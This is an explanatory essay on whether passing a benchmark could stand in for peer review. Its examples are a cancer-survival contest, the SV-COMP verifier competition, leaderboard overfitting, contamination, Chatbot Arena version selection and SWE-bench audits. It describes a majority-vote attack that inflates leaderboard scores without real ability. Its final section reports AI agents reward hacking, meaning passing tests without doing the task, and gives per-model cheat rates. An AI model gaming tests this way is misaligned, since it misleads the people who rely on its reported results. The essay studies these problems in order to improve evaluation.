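Before a contest to predict the survival of breast cancer patients, the organisers asked the medical research journal *Science Translational Medicine* whether it would publish a paper on the winning model as the prize. The editors considered whether a win could replace peer review and decided that it could not. They explain why in *Dreaming of Biomedicine's Future*, which the journal published with the winning paper in 2013.

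Sage Bionetworks and DREAM, a project that runs contests in computational biology, organised the challenge. Entrants received data on 1,981 women with breast cancer, including their ages, tumour sizes, gene activity and any extra or missing copies of stretches of DNA. They trained models on the data and uploaded the source code to a shared platform, which scored each model on held-out patients and posted the results on a public leaderboard.

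The score was the concordance index, which measures how well a model puts patients in order of risk:

$$C = \frac{\text{pairs of patients in the right order}}{\text{pairs whose order is known}}.$$

Suppose three patients die after two, five and nine years, and a model gives them risks of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4. It correctly ranks the first patient above the other two but reverses the second and third, so it gets two of the three pairs right and scores 0.67. Random guesses would average 0.5. If two patients are both still alive, nobody knows who will die first, so that pair does not count. The index measures only order, so a model that doubled everyone's risk would keep its score, even though those numbers would frighten patients needlessly.

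Entrants could tune their models to the leaderboard, so the organisers chose the winner by retesting the best models on a new set of patients.

The editors' main objection to relying on the result was that the meaning of a win depends on how the organisers set up the contest. Before the contest began, the editors chose peer reviewers and placed them on the organising team, an arrangement the journal called "Challenge-assisted review." Referees normally see a test only after it is over, but these reviewers could ask for changes before it was run. The disadvantage is that people who help to design a test may later find it hard to criticise. After the winners submitted their manuscript, the journal also sent it for advisory peer review, which allowed further objections.

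The editors also helped set the criteria for winning. If no model had met them, there would have been no winner and no paper. This keeps a journal from publishing a poor model just because it beat the others. One entry ranks first even when they all fail, as in DARPA's 2004 desert race, which no vehicle finished.

In the cancer contest, models had to beat 60 others that expert programmers had built in a preliminary round, as well as an older predictor that used the activity of 70 genes. The winners, Cheng and two colleagues, started from groups of genes they had already linked to several types of cancer. They combined these groups with other information about the patients in various ways and kept the combinations that improved the predictions.

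The threshold was demanding, but passing it did not show whether the winning model was better than the gene tests already in clinical use, which is what a doctor would want to know. The editors acknowledged that it might be no better, because nobody had compared them. The embedded reviewers could influence the design of the contest, but the paper still appeared without that comparison.

The procedure also took a lot of organising. Referees needed the data, the platform and the ability to rerun each entrant's code. This was easy here because Sage had built a platform for the purpose. Readers could use the data too, but only for six months. For all that work, the journal got one paper on a winning model and a separate report by the organisers, which went through ordinary peer review. The editors called the procedure an experiment, but they did not have other referees judge the winning paper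 in the usual way, so it is hard to know what the new procedure added.

### The contest for software checkers

SV-COMP is an annual contest at the TACAS conference for verifiers, which are programs that check other programs. A verifier takes a program and a requirement, such as never using memory the program has already released. It tries to prove that the program always meets the requirement or to find a case where it does not.

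Under the 2024 rules in SV-COMP's *Call for Participation*, the organisers ran every verifier with a limit of 15 minutes of processor time for each task and 15 gigabytes of memory. A verifier could answer "true" if the program met the requirement, "false" if it did not, or "unknown." For most kinds of task, it also had to supply evidence, such as a sequence of steps that leads to the error, and it got credit only if another program, called a validator, could confirm that evidence.

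The scoring rule punished wrong answers severely.

| Verifier's answer | Program meets the requirement | Program violates it |
|---|---|---|
| True | +2 | −32 |
| False | −16 | +1 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

A correct "true" earns more than a correct "false" because the organisers expect finding an error to be easier than proving there is none. The largest penalty is for missing an error, since someone might then rely on a faulty program.

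Suppose a verifier proves 100 programs correct and also says "true" about seven programs that contain errors. Its score is

$$100 \times 2 - 7 \times 32 = 200 - 224 = -24.$$

The verifier was right 93.5% of the time, which would pass many accuracy thresholds. But a verifier that proved one program correct and answered "unknown" for the other 106 would score 2 and rank above it.

The break-even point follows from the table. If a verifier's "true" answers are right with probability $p$, it gains on average when

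$$2p - 32(1-p) > 0,$$

which means $p$ must be above about 94.1%. The calculation for "false" gives the same figure, because both of its numbers are half as large. A verifier that is less sure than that does better to answer "unknown." Guessing is hopeless. If half the programs contain errors, random answers of "true" and "false" lose 11.25 points per task on average, even if the validators accept all the evidence for correct answers.

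None of this decided who could publish a paper. To enter in 2024, a verifier had to read the input and start work on more than half of the training programs. It could crash after that and still qualify. It also had to run on Linux, produce evidence in the right format, and be available for anyone to download and test. A jury then selected papers about qualified verifiers for the conference proceedings. Each paper had to describe the verifier well enough for someone to run it in the contest and meet the conference's scientific standards. The developers of the verifier with −24 points could therefore still publish a paper about it.

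The organisers have since simplified the entry rules. Under the 2026 rules on SV-COMP's *Submission* page, a verifier must pass automatic checks of its files, carry a suitable licence and differ from the other entries in its ideas or its code. The files must include a short script that runs the verifier on simple examples. Each verifier also needs a member on the jury, usually one of its developers, so the entrants help to run the contest.

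Before 2026, teams had to submit a paper to take part. Papers are now optional, limited to four pages and due after the results are public. The organisers ask authors to discuss where their verifier succeeded or failed and why, which the later deadline makes possible. A frank account of a poor result could be more useful to other developers than the score.

Readers of the results may still miss some failures. A team can enter a large category and hide its score on one part of it, such as programs that calculate with decimal fractions. The results table then shows only a dash for that part, although the hidden score still counts towards the category total.

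The greatest danger was that a dishonest developer could build a verifier that recognised each task and returned a stored answer. This was possible because the organisers drew the contest tasks from training programs they had published in advance. They published the programs because the definition of the C programming language leaves some behaviour open, and everyone had to agree beforehand on what each program was supposed to mean.

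The 2024 rules therefore forbade verifiers from choosing their settings by a task's name, category or hash (a short code computed from the file's contents). Developers also had to avoid identifying tasks by names inside a program, such as variable names, which the organisers could change before the contest. Verifiers were allowed to detect that a program used certain standard functions, such as the one that reserves memory, and adjust their approach. It is hard to draw a sharp line between this and recognising a group of similar tasks, and the rules contain no figures on how often anyone crossed it.

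People also had to check the organisers' answers. Participants could compare the results with the answers they expected and take any disagreement to the chair. Without this check, a verifier would have lost 16 points for finding an error in a program that the organisers had wrongly labelled as correct.

### What remained for people to decide

In all three cases, people still judged the paper after the program had passed. The forecasting journal could reject a paper for a poor test result alone, but a good result only made it eligible for review. In the cancer contest, a good result came closest to being enough for publication, but the editors still brought in reviewers before and after the contest. At SV-COMP, the jury read the papers.

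The requirements that applied to many papers were low. A forecasting method had to beat the simplest baseline, and until 2026 a verifier had to start work on half the training programs. The cancer contest set a much higher standard and fixed its criteria before anyone entered, but only for a single prize. The expectation that forecasting methods would compete with the M3 entrants came closest to a high standard for every paper, but it depended on 17-year-old data.

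A low bar mainly saves time. According to the forecasting journal's 2023 figures, it took about six days on average to reject a paper without review and about 100 to reject one after review. If the journal's reviewers were as good at spotting poor papers as those at NeurIPS, they would have rejected many of the methods that lost to the naive forecast anyway, but three months later and after several people had worked on the reviews. Someone would have to trace what became of the methods in the rejected papers to find out how many good ideas the journal lost.

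## Whether a public test keeps its value when everyone must pass it

A benchmark gate has to separate good programs from weak ones, even after thousands of researchers have tried to pass it. Even a new test misclassifies some programs, because it has a limited number of items. These errors can become more common as people reuse the test, or when its items end up in models' training data.

### Luck in a single entry

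Suppose a journal publishes work on spam filters. Its test consists of 500 emails that no entrant has seen, and a filter must sort at least 80% of them correctly. One of the entries would sort 82% of all emails correctly, so it ought to pass. But the 500 emails may happen to include more hard ones than usual. If a program's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ items, its score typically differs from $p$ by about one standard error, which is

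$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For this filter the standard error is $\sqrt{0.82 \times 0.18 / 500}$, or 1.72 percentage points. The filter fails if its score is more than 2 points too low, which is 1.16 standard errors. Under a normal curve, this happens about 12% of the time. A filter with a true accuracy of 78% has a standard error of 1.85 points and needs 2 points of luck to pass, which it gets about 14% of the time. (The curve is an approximation. Adding up the exact probabilities gives about 11% and 15%.)

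If the journal receives 100 filters of each kind, it will reject about 12 that should pass and admit about 14 that should fail. With 10,000 emails, the standard errors shrink to about 0.4 points, and each of these mistakes happens less than once in a million entries. But a filter with a true accuracy of 80.5% would still fail about one time in ten. Testing on more emails narrows the range of accuracies around the bar where the result is uncertain, but halving that range takes four times as many emails.

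### Many programs on one test

Every further program is another chance for an undeserved score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on contest leaderboards, begin with a standard limit on this problem. If people choose $k$ programs before they see any results from the test, then

$$\Pr(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

For one program tested on $n$ items, the chance of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. With $k$ programs, the chance that at least one has such an error is at most $k$ times that bound. The exponential term shrinks so quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows that a small increase in $\varepsilon$ offsets even a huge $k$. On 10,000 items, there is a 95% chance that a single program's score is within 1.4 points of its true accuracy. Covering 1,000 programs at once requires a margin of 2.3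 points, and covering a million requires 3.0.

Developers usually enter one program, look at the score, change something and enter again, rather than choosing all their programs in advance. The formula must then cover every program that a developer might have entered if the earlier scores had been different. On 10,000 items there are 10,001 possible scores for the first entry, and each could lead to a different second entry. Each of those could lead to 10,001 different third entries. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) counts up to $(n+1)^{k-1}$ possible programs over $k$ entries on $n$ items. With that number in the formula, the margin for 100 entries is about 21 points, compared with 2 points for 100 programs chosen in advance.

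### A good score with no ability

That margin is pessimistic, but Blum and Hardt describe an attack that really does produce large errors. Suppose the spam test has 1,000 emails, and the journal keeps the answers secret but tells entrants their scores. The attacker never reads an email. A slightly strengthened version of the attack has three steps:

1. Write 500 lists of 1,000 random answers and enter each list.
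2. If a list scores under half, reverse every answer in it, so that a score of 49% becomes 51%.
3. For each email, take the answer that most of the 500 lists now give, and enter the result.

A random list usually misses 50% by a little. After the reversals, the lists are right about 51.3% of the time on average. On any one email, then, about 256 of the 500 lists are right, six more than half. The number varies by about 11 from one email to another, so a lead of six is enough to make the majority right on about 71% of the emails. More generally, the expected score is about

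$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the area under the normal curve up to that point. With 2,000 lists it would be about 87%.

On new emails the same method would be right half the time, because it only recovers some of the answers to this test. Blum and Hardt throw away the lists that score under half instead of reversing them. Their version would reach about 66% here. They prove that the attacker's advantage grows roughly with $\sqrt{k/n}$.

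Few researchers would do this on purpose, but someone who tries a hundred small changes to a spam filter and keeps those that raise the score is also collecting hints about the answers. If the journal published the answers so that anyone could run the test at home, researchers could get them without the attack.

### Reporting only clear improvements

The attack works because the journal reports small differences between scores. Blum and Hardt propose a rule, the Ladder, that hides them. The organiser chooses a step, such as one percentage point, and remembers the best score reported so far. If a new entry beats it by more than the step, the organiser reports the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old one. This is how one developer's entries might go:

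| Entry | Measured score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3% | 78% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 78% |
| 3 | 77.4% | 78% |
| 4 | 79.4% | 79% |
| 5 | 79.9% | 79% |

The developer cannot tell that the second entry was better than the third. With a step of one point, the reported score can rise only about 100 times, however many entries there are, so far fewer sequences of scores are possible than when the organiser reports everything. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best reported score grows at most in proportion to

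$$\left(\frac{\log (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Going from 1,000 entries to a million would raise this limit by less than a quarter.

The Ladder's guarantee is still too loose for a journal to rely on. With 10,000 items and 1,000 entries, it allows an error of about 16 points, even with the best choice of step. The Ladder did much better than that in the paper's own trial of the attack, which used 4,000 hidden answers. Its reported scores stayed within the range chance would produce, while ordinary scores soon became badly inflated.

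They also replayed 1,785 entries from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, using a version of the rule that sets the step size automatically. The resulting ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's. When they compared the top ten entries on 8,400 other photos, only those ranked eighth and ninth were significantly worse than the leader after correction for multiple comparisons. A journal that accepted only new records would often be choosing between programs whose test scores did not differ significantly.

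The Ladder treats each entrant separately, which is a weakness when one person uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A journal would have thousands of authors, many of whom share results with one another. For such cases, Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter variant that compares each entry with the scores already on the leaderboard, whoever entered them.

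### What happened to heavily used tests

By the late 2010s, researchers had good theoretical reasons to expect that the most popular image benchmarks had lost their value as tests. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building new tests for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which had been in use for almost ten years. They took new images from the original sources and had people label them using the original instructions. Then they ran old and recent programs on both the original and the new tests.

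| Program | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best program | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, older method (random features) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, best program | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every program did worse on the new images, but the newest programs lost less than older ones. This suggests that years of tuning to the old images did not cause the drop, since tuning should have hurt the newest programs most, as their developers had seen the most scores. A gain of one point on the original test went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. The programs ranked in nearly the same order on the old and new images.

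Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they instead picked the ImageNet photos with the most agreement among labellers, average accuracy rose by about 14 points, to above the original level. They could not rule out that overfitting had lowered every program's accuracy by about the same amount.

The drop in scores matters if the pass mark is fixed. At least 30 of the programs in the ImageNet comparison scored over 75% on the original test, and none did on the new one. A journal that required a score over 75% would therefore have rejected every program on the new test, even though their code hadn't changed. A journal that instead required programs to beat AlexNet would have made almost the same decisions on both tests.

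Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked beyond images in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, also from 2019, by comparing public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 entries each. If entrants had overfitted, their public scores would have been higher than their private ones.

Most contests showed little overfitting. In one with 35,247 entries, scores on the two parts of the test stayed close throughout. Even among the top tenth of entries, where overfitting should be worst, the gap was usually around one point or less. Of the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, five had large average gaps. Three of those had 209 or fewer items in one part of the test, one had data from only seven people, and one had not divided its items at random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

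More recent studies support the same conclusion. Bönisch and Losaria reviewed 15 years of Kaggle and found that entrants' models generally worked well on unseen data. Automatic searches for a program's best settings can also fit too closely to the data used to choose those settings. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no sign of this in about 60% of the searches it examined.

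The Kaggle study is encouraging for shared tests, but overfitting could only hurt Kaggle entrants, because the private score decides the prizes. If a journal judged papers by the public score, an author would benefit from any increase in it, even one that came from overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues also question whether limits on reuse make tests more reliable. But Kaggle limits entries and hides the answers, so its contests cannot show what would happen without those precautions.

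### Small tests and small gains

In *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, Kooklan (2026) reviewed the changes he had made to his 2026 entry in a Kaggle contest and compared their effects on its public and private scores. Programs in the contest had to measure muscles in ultrasound images, including the angle and length of their fibre bundles. The test had only 309 images, of which 103 counted towards the public score and 206 towards the private one.

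Some scanners store images with pixels that are not square, which distorts angles. Correcting for this reduced the error score by 0.029 on the public images and 0.037 on the private ones, so the improvement was real. Late in the contest, Kooklan also tried 20 smaller corrections, most of which changed the public score by less than the 0.005 to 0.008 he estimated as normal variation. Only nine of the 20 changed the private score in the same direction as the public one, when about ten would be expected by chance.

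The entry still finished 69th of 690, so the small corrections did no great damage, but Kooklan could not use them to tell which version was better. In many specialised fields, a journal would struggle to collect more than a few hundred expertly labelled items, and a small gain claimed on such a test would not show that a paper's program was better either.

### Why the older tests lasted

One explanation for the survival of ImageNet is that researchers kept submitting similar programs. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet programs in pairs and counted how often both were right or both wrong about an image. If two programs have error rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and make their mistakes independently, they should agree in this sense with probability

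$$\mu_1\mu_2 + (1-\mu_1)(1-\mu_2).$$

The formula predicts 62% agreement for these programs on average, but the actual figure was 85%. When two programs make nearly the same mistakes, the second has little chance of being right by luck where the first was wrong.

By the standard calculation, a test of 50,000 images can score about 257,000 programs of average accuracy, chosen in advance, before the chance that any score is off by more than one point reaches 5%. Taking the programs' similarity into account allows about four times as many, though it helps less with random answer lists, which have little in common. If five programs had been entered for each of the 40,458 papers that ICLR received for 2027, there would have been about 202,000 entries. A large enough test could therefore handle a whole conference, provided that nobody chose programs by looking at scores.

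Blum and Hardt offer another explanation. Researchers who pay attention only when a program clearly beats the previous best are unknowingly following something like the Ladder, because they ignore the small differences that an attacker would use.

### When the model has seen the test

The programs in the ImageNet comparison trained on known collections of images, but outsiders usually do not know exactly what text a language model trained on, so they cannot tell whether that text included the test. Unlike overfitting through repeated entries, this contamination can happen before the developer has seen any scores.

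*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites audits that found overlaps of over 45% on question-answering benchmarks. It also cites a test in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, supplied hidden answers from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU 57% of the time, well above chance. These figures suggest that the questions were in the model's training data, but they don't show how much this raised its score.

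A simple calculation gives an idea of the possible size. Suppose a model can answer 70% of unfamiliar questions and remembers the answers to a share $c$ of the test. Its score is

$$c + 0.7(1-c),$$

which reaches 80% when $c$ is one third. Making the test longer would reduce luck, but it would not help here if the model remembered a third of the longer test too. The authors of the submission may have no idea that this has happened, particularly if they built their program on another company's model.

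Contamination also affects smaller fields. Kooklan wanted to compare his program with human experts on a separate public set of 35 muscle images. He found that 26 of them showed the same tissue as images in the training data of both the contest and an earlier program. That left nine, which he considered too few to rank methods.

Hardt, in the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares contamination to exam preparation. A weaker student who has crammed may beat a better one who has not. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before the test, so that all are equally prepared. This could make rankings fairer, but a journal would need access to each model's internal parameters and the computing power to retrain it. Many authors use commercial models that they can reach only through a company's servers, so they could not supply the parameters.

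### Testing many versions and publishing one

The Chatbot Arena leaderboard illustrates that fresh questions do not prevent every problem. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into ratings. Visitors keep writing new requests, so no developer can memorise the test.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena leaderboard let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, while the researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

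They entered two identical copies of one Cohere model to see how much luck could affect a rating. One copy got 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. The difference was well within the margins of error, but a company that could publish only the higher rating would have gained four places without improving its model. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

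Choosing among versions would also help at a journal. On the 500-email test, a filter with a true accuracy of 78% has about a 14% chance of passing. If a laboratory made 27 such filters and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be $1 - 0.86^{27}$, or about 98%. Shared errors would lower that chance, but a laboratory that could afford to make many versions would still have an advantage over a student with one.

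Companies also received different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with openly available parameters together got about 30%. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's final training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on a test with similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. Developers may therefore be able to train for the Arena even if visitors submit new requests every day, because the new requests may closely resemble earlier ones.

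### The cost of a detailed report

Authors who fail a test will want to know why, and reviewers may want a breakdown by task. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that such detail can make a test lose its value faster. The Ladder protects a test with a single overall score because only a new record reveals anything about the test. If users can weight five or ten tasks as they like, many more entries can set a record under some weighting, and each one reveals a little more.

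They prove that, in the worst case, the number of items needed for a reliable test grows with $\log k$ if the number of tasks is fixed, where $k$ is the number of entries. If the number of tasks also grows in proportion to $\log k$, the number of items needed eventually grows with $\sqrt{k}$. Going from 10,000 entries to a million multiplies $\log k$ by 1.5 and $\sqrt{k}$ by 10.

They also attacked stored results from four language model benchmarks. Each entry was a simple program that sent every question to one of two existing models, chosen at random. The attacker then used a majority vote to combine the entries that had looked promising, much as in the spam example. Under one reporting rule, the attacker saw an entry's average score only if it set a new record. Under the other, the attacker saw an entry's task scores unless an earlier entry had matched or beaten it on every task.

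| Benchmark | False winners, record averages only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM | 61.2% | 100% |

A false winner came first on the items in use but not on items the researchers had held back. Task scores produced more false winners than the alternative on every benchmark, with an average rate of 95% compared with 48.5%. The final program did not come first on the fresh items in any trial.

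The attacks used 2,048 entries on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, far more than a journal would allow one author. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development would cause the same problem. They also tried reporting only improvements above a larger margin. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a point cut false winners to 8.4% with averages but only to 66.8% with task scores. Wider margins reduced false winners further but could also hide real progress.

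### What a journal could do

The most obvious precaution is a held-out test, but outsiders couldn't rerun it, and public reruns are much of the reason people who distrust referees like a benchmark requirement. Wohnig and colleagues warn that a private test gives its curator sole control over access, updates and scoring. A journal could publish similar practice items with answers so that anyone could check roughly how good a program is, but its decision would still depend on items that only the journal had seen.

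Limiting the number of entries would reduce openness less. If the attack on the spam test used five random lists instead of 500, it would reach only about 52%. The limit would have to apply to a whole project, because otherwise a laboratory with ten members could enter ten times as often. It would be hardest on authors who lack good development data of their own, since they depend most on the journal's scores.

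A journal could also tell authors only whether they had passed. Until a developer's first pass, every answer is "fail," so the developer learns nothing that could guide the next entry. The bound for programs chosen in advance therefore applies to that developer's entries, even though they come one after another. On 10,000 items, the margin after 1,000 failed entries would be about two points, much smaller than for entries guided by exact scores. However, rejected authors would not know whether their program had missed by one email or by 1,000, and readers would not see the scores of accepted programs. The protection also weakens over time, because other developers can use what they learn about which programs passed.

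Singh and colleagues' first recommendation against selective submission is to publish every result permanently, including those of private versions. They also suggest a public limit on how many versions each company can test privately, such as three at a time. If a journal published every result, readers could see that a program had passed on its 27th attempt. But authors would lose some privacy, and a record of failures might discourage people from entering unusual programs.

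New test items prevent contamination if the journal uses them before they can leak. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) discusses a "sealed exam" on private data for programs that map damaged buildings from satellite images, and warns that reported scores can leak information indirectly. But each new test also gives a program another chance to pass by luck. If authors could resubmit the 78% filter unchanged to a fresh set of 500 emails each year, it would have about a 53% chance of passing at least once in five years.

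The ImageNet experiment suggests that a new test may also be harder or easier than the last, however carefully its makers copy the old procedure. The journal could handle this by running a baseline on the same new items and requiring programs to beat it. Comparing programs directly also takes fewer items. If two programs with accuracies near 76% agree on 85% of items, as the ImageNet programs did on average, measuring the difference between them takes about 40% as many items as it would if their errors were independent. The journal would have to keep a frozen copy of the baseline to ensure that it had not seen the new items.

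Wohnig and colleagues propose a design called PeerBench, in which the organisers replace a fixed share of the questions in every round. Before each round, they publish a short code computed from the questions and answers, so that nobody can change them later without detection. They eventually release the retired questions so that outsiders can check them for errors and bias, and never use those questions again for official scores.

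Publishing questions once they are retired restores much of the openness that secrecy removes, but only after a delay. Krier and Wang would spend $5 million on a test, so replacing a fifth of its questions each year might cost around $1 million. Programs would also be harder to compare across years because their scores would come from different questions. And a researcher whose program failed this spring couldn't find out whether some of the journal's answers were wrong until it retired the questions.

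## Whether a passing score shows that the program does what is wanted

A journal could remove luck and overuse from its benchmark and still admit the wrong programs. Suppose it tests route planners on 10,000 new maps that no author has seen, and Courier's routes average 41 kilometres. Another 10,000 maps of the same kind would give almost the same figure. But if the maps leave out one-way streets, a driver who obeyed the signs might have to cover 48 kilometres, and the score would understate the distance of real deliveries. Overfitting can't explain this error, because the maps were new, and a larger test would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely.

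Psychologists have the same difficulty with intelligence tests and school exams, and they call the study of it validity theory. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt it to benchmarks. In the version they follow, validity belongs to a conclusion that somebody draws from a score, not to the test itself. If $M$ stands for the measured scores, $A$ for a set of assumptions and $I$ for the conclusion, then the scores and the assumptions together must imply the conclusion:

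$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I.$$

The conclusion is only as well supported as the assumptions in $A$. Courier's 41-kilometre result supports the claim that it plans routes of about that length on similar maps, and this claim needs few assumptions. The claim that it would save a delivery company fuel needs several more, including one about one-way streets. Freiesleben and Zezulka want researchers to state the conclusion they hope to draw, list its assumptions, look for evidence for and against each one, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

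An editor who relies on a gate draws two conclusions from a pass. One is that the program works. Adapted to a journal, Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions for this would be roughly:

- The tasks cover what users need from the program.
- The scoring accepts correct work and rejects faulty work.
- The program earned its score by doing the task.

The other conclusion is that the program advances the field, which also assumes:

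- The program's advantage holds on other reasonable tests of the same ability.
- The advantage is large and consistent enough to matter.
- The ranking doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice about how to combine results.

Freiesleben and Zezulka add separate conditions for basing a decision on a score. The decision rule has to reflect what is useful, treat different groups fairly and do no harm to the wider system. So even a perfect measure of what a program can do would not settle whether a journal should reject a paper based on its program's score.

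### Patches that maintainers would refuse

In software, it is fairly easy to check whether a program that passes a benchmark also does what is wanted, because people who know the code can read the program. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for AI programmers with 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each task began as a real report of a fault or missing feature, which somebody later resolved by changing the code. A model gets the report and the code from before that change, and writes a patch, or set of changes. The patch must then pass all of the benchmark's tests, which the model has not seen. Some check that the patch resolves the report, and others check that the rest of the software still works.

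METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, studied whether real projects would accept these patches. It recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models released in 2024 and 2025; 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and it didn't tell the maintainers where any patch came from.

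The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human patches, so METR divided all acceptance rates by 68%. A model that got 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The models' acceptance rates averaged 34.9 percentage points below their benchmark scores before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. METR concludes that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the patches that pass.

Some of the rejected patches passed every test but did not fix the reported bug. Others fixed it but broke something else, and others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality.

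Some of this would not matter to a journal, which can accept clumsy code if a new algorithm works, so "half" is probably too high an estimate of how many passing programs fail to work. But a lack of polish does not seem to explain the whole gap. METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch was to one they would accept. Even when it counted every patch more than 80% of the way there as a pass, the models scored only about half as well as on the benchmark.

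The study has other limits. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments, so METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and the newest model in the study is more than a year old. But an editor who looks only at the score would be in much the same position as someone who accepts a first attempt without reading it.

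### Correct work that fails

Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found. The reviewers judged that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

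The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions. A programmer who solved the problem correctly but gave the function another name would fail. Another 18.8% had tests for behavior the description did not mention. One description mentions a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a patch that repaired three, so a model that fixes only the fault described still fails.

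The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for a strong model. It comes to 82 flawed tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the 362 tasks outside that difficult group may include more. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the share of flawed tasks at only 5% to 10%. The two estimates may use different definitions of a flaw.

If no program could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score when OpenAI wrote was 80.9%. A journal with a threshold of 85% would then have required something other than correct code. Some models did pass tasks of this kind, which OpenAI attributes to contamination, since the fixes had been public for years. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the release that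 introduced it. On a faulty task, remembering the original fix may be the only reliable way to pass. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark for these reasons and advised other developers to do the same.

METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found valid patches for only one task. This result is consistent with OpenAI's evidence, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, where unfair tests should be more common, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. A benchmark requirement would reject valid programs most often on the hardest tasks, where a new method can best show its value.

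OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public part of the benchmark as suspicious. AI agents then examined those tasks in detail, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 of them broken. Human engineers, five per task, put the number at 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

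That audit found that some tests were too strict, while others checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers considered the second fault the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80%, at least 10% of the tasks must be both broken and passed, and the pass rate doesn't show how many of those solutions are complete.

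### Programs that pass without doing the task

A program with an honest mistake may pass a weak test. AI agents also sometimes pass a test without doing what it is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. A program written by an agent could therefore pass a journal's benchmark without implementing the method described in the paper, and the human authors may not know.

Models differ widely in how often they do this. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%, according to *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site East Money (东方财富网). Grok 4.7 had the second highest, 50.9%.

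An editor can't tell from these figures what share of submissions would contain a cheat. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to measure cheating, and it keeps them private so that developers cannot train on them. An author might also notice a cheat and remove it before submitting. But the rates vary so much between models that whether a submission contains a cheat could depend more on the author's choice of model than on the author's honesty.

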